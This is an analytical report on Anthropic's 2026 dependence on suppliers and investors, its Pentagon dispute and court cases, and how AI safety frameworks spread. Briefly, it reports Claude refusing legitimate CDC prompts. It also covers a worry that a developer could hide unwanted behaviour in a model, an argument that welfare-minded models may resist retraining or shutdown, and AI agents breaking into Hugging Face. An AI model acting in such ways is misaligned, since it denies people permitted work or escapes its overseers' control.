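By the end of 2026, retaliation would also have been politically dangerous for Nvidia. Senators from both parties were attacking its China sales, and *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saying he would demand that the company preserve all related documents. If Nvidia had punished a customer for supporting export controls, investigators might well have found out. Anthropic did not yet have this protection when Amodei spoke at Davos. Trump had just sided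 with Nvidia, so Anthropic was criticising both its investor and the president's policy.

Anthropic's persistence is less surprising given its own interests. Chinese developers with fewer chips are weaker competitors, and chips that Nvidia doesn't ship to China may be available to American buyers, including Anthropic, which has been short of compute. Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) argues that Huang's troubles helped other giant AI firms as well as those who want a harder line on China.

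Some evidence suggests that Anthropic wants more than protection from competitors. In his July statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would do nothing to stop criminals from misusing them. Such a ban would have shielded Anthropic from cheap Chinese rivals, but Amodei wrote that such protection "has never been my goal". Anthropic also gave up sales when it barred Chinese-owned companies. Its concern about China therefore looks sincere. But its convictions and its commercial interests both favor limits on chip exports, so its willingness to annoy Nvidia is weak evidence of how it would behave if speaking out helped its rivals.

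OpenAI and Google were still members of ITI when Anthropic left, and ITI said its membership agreed that the bills would harm American technology. Both companies have large interests in selling technology abroad, so they may have opposed the bills on their merits. Their position doesn't establish that they were afraid of Nvidia.

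## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a government threat that ran through suppliers

Nvidia had little leverage over Anthropic because Anthropic could get computing power elsewhere. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, threatened to cut Anthropic off from nearly all of its large suppliers at once. He wanted it to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude.

### The two limits

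US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using a special version called Claude Gov in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users more freedom than its ordinary customers, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example. But its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself.

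These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic can't see what military users ask Claude Gov or shut the model down once the Pentagon has installed it, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from such surveillance.

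In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Then he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a product endangers national security systems and may be excluded from them. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

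Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### An order to Anthropic's suppliers

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

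Losing the Pentagon's direct business would hardly have hurt Anthropic, because the 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, a tiny fraction of the company's revenue. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military. If they had followed Hegseth's order literally, the three cloud companies would have had to stop renting computers to Anthropic and selling Claude to their customers. Nvidia would have had to end its technical partnership and presumably its investment.

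Having several suppliers protects Anthropic against any one of them, but not against a customer that can pressure all of them at once. Anthropic would have had almost nowhere to move its work while the ban lasted.

Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a ban. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported it and did not defend it, but Hegseth never withdrew it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it. A contractor might therefore obey the ban to protect its next contract, even if the Pentagon never punished anyone.

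More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### What the formal designations covered

On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations, which relied on two statutes and were much narrower than his post. In a blog post on 5 March, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei argued that a designation could not restrict contractors' dealings with Anthropic that were unrelated to their Pentagon contracts.

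| Measure | What it prohibited | Position in the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | The district court found it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | The district court found it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252, a military procurement law | Anthropic's products in national security systems, including through subcontractors | The district court set it aside |
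| Designation under section 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it for Pentagon work | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has requested a rehearing |

Even a narrow designation creates work for suppliers. Contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon, so they had to find it, remove it and check that the products still met their contracts.

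### What suppliers and investors did

By 6 March, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had said they would keep offering Claude for work that did not involve the Pentagon, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). Lamba (2026) reported in *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* that Amazon also helped customers move their Pentagon work to other models on its cloud. Amazon thus followed the formal designation but ignored the wider ban, and it could keep customers' business whether they used Claude or another model.

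Microsoft (2026) went further, filing a brief on 10 March that asked the California court to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It explained that it had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the Pentagon, and that Hegseth had given the Pentagon six months to switch but contractors no time. No US government had publicly designated an American company in this way before, and Microsoft warned that officials might start using such designations to settle contract disputes.

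Microsoft partly supported Anthropic's limits too. It wrote that AI should not be used to monitor Americans on a mass scale, or put in a role where "autonomous machines could independently start a war". Its wording on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's, because it doesn't rule out a machine choosing and killing targets in a war that humans had already started. GeekWire nevertheless took the statement as agreement with Anthropic on both issues.

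Other companies were less direct. Dear Hueman, a small news site, reports that Amazon and Nvidia joined other technology companies in a letter to Hegseth expressing "concern". Four trade associations filed briefs for Anthropic in the appeals court. One was the ITI, which Anthropic left that September over chip exports. The court lists no briefs from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia in their own names.

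Some employees of rival developers supported Anthropic more openly than their employers did. More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief backing the company, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and Altman later admitted that the timing looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

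Dear Hueman also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's investors were pushing to de-escalate the dispute. This may be the closest thing on the public record to investors pressing Anthropic over a safety commitment. Anthropic kept both limits, but it is unclear whether the investors wanted it to give them up or just to soften its tone. They may also have been lobbying the government.

### Whether the suppliers' stakes protected Anthropic

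The suppliers' stakes in Anthropic probably helped. Microsoft had a large computing contract with Anthropic, and Amazon and Google were large shareholders, so all three would have lost a great deal by obeying Hegseth's post. None of them withdrew afterwards. Amazon and Google bought more shares that spring, and SpaceX, itself a military contractor, became a supplier.

But the companies had other reasons to object. A contractor has an interest in stopping the defence secretary from choosing its other customers, whether or not it owns shares in one of them. Many of Anthropic's supporters in court, including 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers, had no evident financial stake. The size of a company's stake also didn't predict how far it went in supporting Anthropic. Amazon had invested more in Anthropic than Microsoft had pledged, but of the two, only Microsoft filed its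 own brief.

The suppliers also never had to choose between Anthropic and their military contracts. Lin blocked Hegseth's ban on 26 March, 27 days after he announced it, and there is no public sign that any company lost Pentagon work for continuing to deal with Anthropic. If Amazon had been forced to choose, it might have given up Anthropic despite its stake in the company. The later investments and leases all came after the injunction, when suppliers faced less risk.

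The suppliers mainly defended Anthropic's ability to do business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all signed Pentagon contracts with terms similar to those Anthropic refused. Google agreed to "any lawful purpose" terms in April, the month after it promised to keep selling Claude to other customers. It could support Anthropic as a shareholder and supplier while its own model took over some of the military work.

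### The Pentagon's fear of depending on Anthropic

Hegseth and Michael also made a serious argument about dependence. An army that builds a model into its operations can't easily replace it in the middle of a war, which gives the model's maker leverage over the army. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Elected leaders and their appointees are supposed to make those decisions, and voters can't remove Amodei.

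Michael gave two examples of what worried him. One was a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

The other example involved an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor, Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude, and there is no evidence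 that Anthropic tried to stop it.

The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no such access. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might hide unwanted behaviour in a future version. This is harder to rule out, because Anthropic trains every new model and the Pentagon's tests could miss such behaviour. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to OpenAI's and Google's models.

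The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Anthropic's open refusal is weak evidence for that, because a company that intended to sabotage its product would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

The concern about dependence was still a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Contractors complicated the switch, since the Pentagon could cancel its own agreement with Anthropic and still receive Claude inside another company's product. That could justify keeping Claude out of military systems altogether, but it doesn't explain why Amazon should stop renting Anthropic the computers that serve its civilian customers.

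### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin's March injunction blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

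Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In her view, the law targets covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

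The government's own conduct helped persuade Lin, who thought it was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Two days later, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had started deploying it, according to news reports.

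On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 has a broader definition, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once.

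In California, the government had relied on one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a developer's restrictions can interfere with legitimate public work, but it falls far short of sabotage.

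The different definitions explain how one designation could fall and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin relied on Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on Michael's complaints about its statements to the press. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Both motives may have played a part, and they are hard to separate because Anthropic announced its refusal publicly. A developer that had refused the same term privately would be a useful comparison, but none is known.

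Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deliberate deception. She did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

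On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November and apparently remained so in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

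In the meantime, the surviving designation may affect more business than it legally covers. It requires contractors to remove Claude only from their Pentagon work, but some may find it simpler and safer to drop it everywhere. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

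## Do safety practices spread through these relationships, or does laxity?

The Pentagon, a powerful customer, spread a looser rule among AI developers by demanding "any lawful use". OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to those Anthropic refused. Anthropic's leaders have long hoped that a careful company can instead draw suppliers and rivals towards its own standards by showing that those standards are affordable.

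### Three ways that companies grow alike

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 paper) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field resemble each other: pressure, imitation and shared professional standards.

Pressure on an organisation comes from governments and anyone else who controls something it needs. In 2026, for example, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

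Companies tend to imitate each other when nobody is sure what works. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Four days later, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made the same commitment.

Professional standards spread among people who share training, conferences and former employers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the field tests models for dangerous abilities.

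DiMaggio and Powell also expected an organisation to grow more like the ones it depends on. If they are right, Anthropic should come to resemble Amazon and Google more than those companies come to resemble Anthropic. But Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objects that researchers in this tradition look mainly for convergence and overlook cases where organisations grow apart, which could also happen among AI developers.

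### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to pause training more powerful models. Eleven other companies have since published frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. The table shows seven of them.

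| Company | First framework | Tie to Anthropic at the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | None, a direct rival |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Google was a shareholder and supplier |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Shareholder and supplier |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | None until November 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | None |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | None until May 2026 |
| Nvidia | 2025 | No investment until November 2025 |

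Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for its policy, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, which is a little longer than "a few". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, otherwise a critic of the policy, also credits it with getting both companies to write frameworks.

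OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their safety policies after Anthropic, which suggests imitation, but they also had other reasons to act. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Many specialists also already favoured such policies. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt work together when they find dangerous abilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that companies should test for such abilities, and 93% that they should pause development if the abilities were dangerous enough. Anthropic probably sped up its rivals and gave them a format to copy, but it is less likely that they would have done nothing without it.

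Business ties explain very little of the pattern. OpenAI had no such tie and published first. Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, published in the same month as Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which had invested nothing in it. If ownership or supply contracts spread safety practices, Amazon should have published earlier than those three.

A deadline explains the cluster in February 2025 much better. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nvidia joined later. The commitments were voluntary, but missing the deadline would have been embarrassing. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, so it may have been responding to the same pressure.

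Legislation came too late to explain why any of these companies first adopted a framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, and California passed SB 53 that September. These measures make frameworks harder to abandon. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a framework. The laws may also be the most lasting result of Anthropic's example, since legislators could borrow a practice that several companies had already accepted.

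The frameworks differed in strictness from the start. OpenAI's first version barred it from releasing a model that it still rated as high-risk after adding safeguards. Google DeepMind's first version listed dangerous abilities to watch for but did not commit the company to a particular safeguard for each. xAI's draft applied only to future systems. xAI's lower grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests how much companies can differ after adopting the same kind of document, although the grade covered more than xAI's framework.

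### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its framework on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the original commitment, quoted in PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

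Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own commitments when it comes to the most dangerous abilities. If a model could help an expert team make a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal or misuse it. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats, though it may do more.

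| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | Anthropic would meet its own standard whatever others did | The full standard is a recommendation for the industry |
| Plans for future safety work | Requirements tied to levels of capability | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
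| Reporting on overall risk | No regular report | A report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic's policy requires it to delay a model that can greatly accelerate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. If a rival introduces a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, the policy commits Anthropic to try to match it but does not require a delay.

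None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which may be the most likely situation. A clear lead would be hard to prove at the moment, since Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI, whose Astra model impressed him. The other condition covers every competitor with such a model, so it isn't met if even one of them is careless.

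That company could be SpaceX. Its Grok models are behind, so they may not count yet. But if Grok caught up without strong safeguards, SpaceX, one of Anthropic's own suppliers, could release Anthropic from its main remaining commitment to wait. This may soon matter if Anthropic is as close to the threshold for these clauses as it has told investors.

Anthropic strengthened some parts of the policy. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic's version history (2026) records that in April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. That month Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in cases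 the commitments don't cover.

These additions help outsiders and trustees see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't replace a rule that could stop it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gave up hard barriers to releasing a model and will instead rely on its own judgment of which arguments are reasonable. Anthropic's best answer is that the old barriers were weaker than they looked. It had left the rules for its highest safety levels largely undefined, and could have kept its promise on paper by making them easy to meet.

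### Competition or suppliers

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

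Company representatives spoke more directly about rivals. One executive saw no point in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to TIME reporting relayed by Semafor. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, Firstpost reported. Nobody mentioned an investor or a cloud provider, but a company that had yielded to one would probably not say so.

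The dates allow for other explanations. An Abu Dhabi fund helped lead Anthropic's latest funding round that same month, and Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect. But a rewrite this large must have taken longer than one meeting, it did not change the two limits Hegseth wanted removed, and Anthropic refused his demand two days later.

Supplier contracts are also a weak explanation for the policy rewrite, because Anthropic signed its large contracts with Amazon, Google and SpaceX afterward. Executives could have loosened the policy in anticipation of those contracts, knowing they would need more capacity. But investors or suppliers worried about delays would have had little reason to ask for regular public reports on how dangerous the models are, or for more power for the trust.

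OpenAI's history also points to competition. In April 2025 it revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its promises conditional on rivals' actions. It may have copied OpenAI or reached the same conclusion under the same pressure. Either way, the looser commitments appeared at rivals with no business tie, as the original frameworks had.

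There is therefore good evidence that competition weakened Anthropic's commitments, but hardly any that a particular supplier or investor did. Competition is not fully separate from the influence of suppliers and investors, however. Amazon and Google also sell computing power to Anthropic's competitors, which can make delay riskier for Anthropic even if neither supplier ever mentions its safety policy. Investors would also be less willing to finance a company that fell behind.

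The framework also provides a way to resist them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic has published no such review, so it is unclear whether the officer examined the revenue targets in Google's funding or the terms of the SpaceX lease.

### Who supports a slower pace

After giving up its unilateral pause, Anthropic began to argue for a collective one. On 4 June 2026 it published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their successors within two years and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause their most advanced work. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its public offering only days earlier. The timing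 invites suspicion, although a call to slow down is an odd way to attract investors who want growth. The call makes more commercial sense if Anthropic expected it to bind its rivals too.

In late July, employees of several laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

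The list of signatories is a rough test of how concern spreads. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes an early copy with 1,134 names, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. At most 18 came from all other employers, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX. Those companies may have fewer people building frontier models, or the organisers may not have approached them. Still, far more people signed at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, than at most of Anthropic's suppliers. The signatures seem to reflect worries shared across the profession more than practices spread through contracts.

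On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
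2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks this needs government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, and to verify it.

So Anthropic was willing to accept inspection alone, but not to slow down alone. Amodei's reason is that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. His challenge is a fair test of sincerity, though a sincere company could fail it if Amodei is right about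 the race with China.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. This makes Anthropic's position more awkward, because it is also asking for limits on that process.

Within nine hours of the essay, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it. Other leaders did not.

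| Leader | Company's tie to Anthropic | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Google is a supplier and shareholder | For |
| Musk, SpaceX | Supplier | For |
| Nadella, Microsoft | Supplier and investor | Welcomes "deliberate pacing", but not control by a handful of companies |
| Huang, Nvidia | Chip maker and investor | Against, and wants no new regulations |
| Altman, OpenAI | None | For |
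| Zuckerberg, Meta | None | Against, and thinks each company should ensure its own safety |

Partners and non-partners appear on both sides, so a business tie doesn't predict a leader's view. A tie may have influenced Musk, who spent time questioning Anthropic's staff before leasing them computers, but he had been warning about AI for years. Leaders' views may depend more on what their companies sell. Huang's company earns more when developers buy more chips, whichever developer is ahead.

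Politics probably had a larger effect. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that the endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators had begun to think that cracking down on AI would win votes. Supporting a slowdown may have been the industry's best chance of avoiding harsher rules.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta was among the signatories (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). It had rejected Amodei's proposal two weeks earlier, so government pressure secured a commitment that Anthropic's example had not, but on easier terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised those terms as "Press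 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### A dispute about model welfare

Some of Anthropic's partners think its own practices are unsafe. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, responded to the September debate with his own essay. Huamani reports that Suleyman agreed with the aim of developing advanced AI safely but objected to Anthropic treating Claude as if it were a person, which he said makes AI more dangerous.

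The disagreement grew in October, when Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether the models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Suleyman thinks that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", TechSpot reported, because he expects models to be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

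His argument has some force, because a model that cares about its own welfare has a reason to resist being retrained or switched off. But he is objecting to what a developer teaches its models, and the October ban restricts what users do. Anthropic could enforce the ban without training Claude to care about it. It is harder to say whether training a model to think about its own interests makes it less obedient in practice. Researchers could test this by comparing models trained with and without such material.

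On this issue, each company regards the other as less cautious. Suleyman worries about losing control of AI, while Anthropic also worries about mistreating something that might be able to suffer. Microsoft invests in Anthropic and supplies it, but neither company has publicly moved towards the other's view. There is no sign that Microsoft has used either role to press its case, and it bought more Anthropic shares in November, after the ban took effect.

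### What employees carry with them

People who change jobs can take safety practices with them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a less direct effect of hiring. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice.

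The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and rivals want to know why they lose them. But Amodei names no company, practice or date, and he benefits if people believe the story. His claim would be more convincing if someone at a rival confirmed that their company had changed a policy after losing candidates. A rival that takes an interest in a practice can also end up improving only its recruiting pitch, without changing how it works.

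Staff moves between companies have had mixed effects. Anthropic's founders brought their concerns from OpenAI, and John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic, signed the July statement as chief scientist of a newer company, Thinking Machines. A professional standard would be expected to spread this way. But when cautious people leave a company, as many of OpenAI's safety researchers did in 2024, fewer people remain to object to its next risky decision. Movement can therefore concentrate caution in a few companies instead of spreading it. People with a shared past also don't necessarily agree, as Suleyman and Hassabis show.

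### Whether the frameworks changed conduct

A company can publish a safety framework without changing its behavior. xAI had had a draft framework for five months when it released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. Google also had a framework when it dropped its pledge on weapons. Dropping the pledge did not violate the framework, which covers catastrophic model capabilities rather than the choice of customers, but it shows how narrow these commitments can be.

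The evidence of changed conduct is better at Anthropic. The company says its policy led it to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It turned on these stricter protections in May 2025 and says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Classifiers are working parts of a product and cost money to run, so they are stronger evidence than a published policy. It is unclear whether the other companies copied Anthropic or were responding to the same danger.

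Anthropic has also fallen short of its own safety rules and loosened them. In 2024 it reported completing some evaluations three days late and running others without basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it turned on the stricter protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic considered the lapses minor, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. These changes came before most of its large supply contracts, so a company can loosen its rules without a supplier asking it to.

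Outsiders could check such things more easily with evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic had begun working with some evaluators of this kind by November 2026. Their most useful evidence would come from a release that was already late, when following the framework would cost the company sales.

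## Does staying at the frontier justify the dependence?

A developer that releases a model late loses sales but still has to pay its suppliers. Anthropic's main reason for accepting this financial pressure is the frontier argument: a cautious developer reduces risk by building the most capable models, because less cautious developers would build them anyway.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early and unusually full statement of the argument for staying at the frontier. Holden Karnofsky has since defended the argument in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, and in an essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in early 2025. His wife is Anthropic's president, and he says he is not a neutral party.

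The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming soon, whether or not any one cautious company helps to build it.
2. Some important safety research needs the most capable models.
3. The companies that build those models have unusual influence over the industry's norms and the government's rules.
4. A cautious company at the frontier will still act cautiously when caution is expensive.

If all four are true, a cautious company has a good reason to buy what it needs to compete, even from people it disagrees with. If the fourth is false, the company mostly adds another competitor to the race.

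### Whether others would build it anyway

In 2023 Anthropic pointed out that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and that more computing power made models predictably better. It expected this to continue and thought it had to prepare for that rather than for the future it hoped for. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He said too many developers "don't want to slow down", and that they would be delighted if Anthropic left because they could then hire people who want to win.

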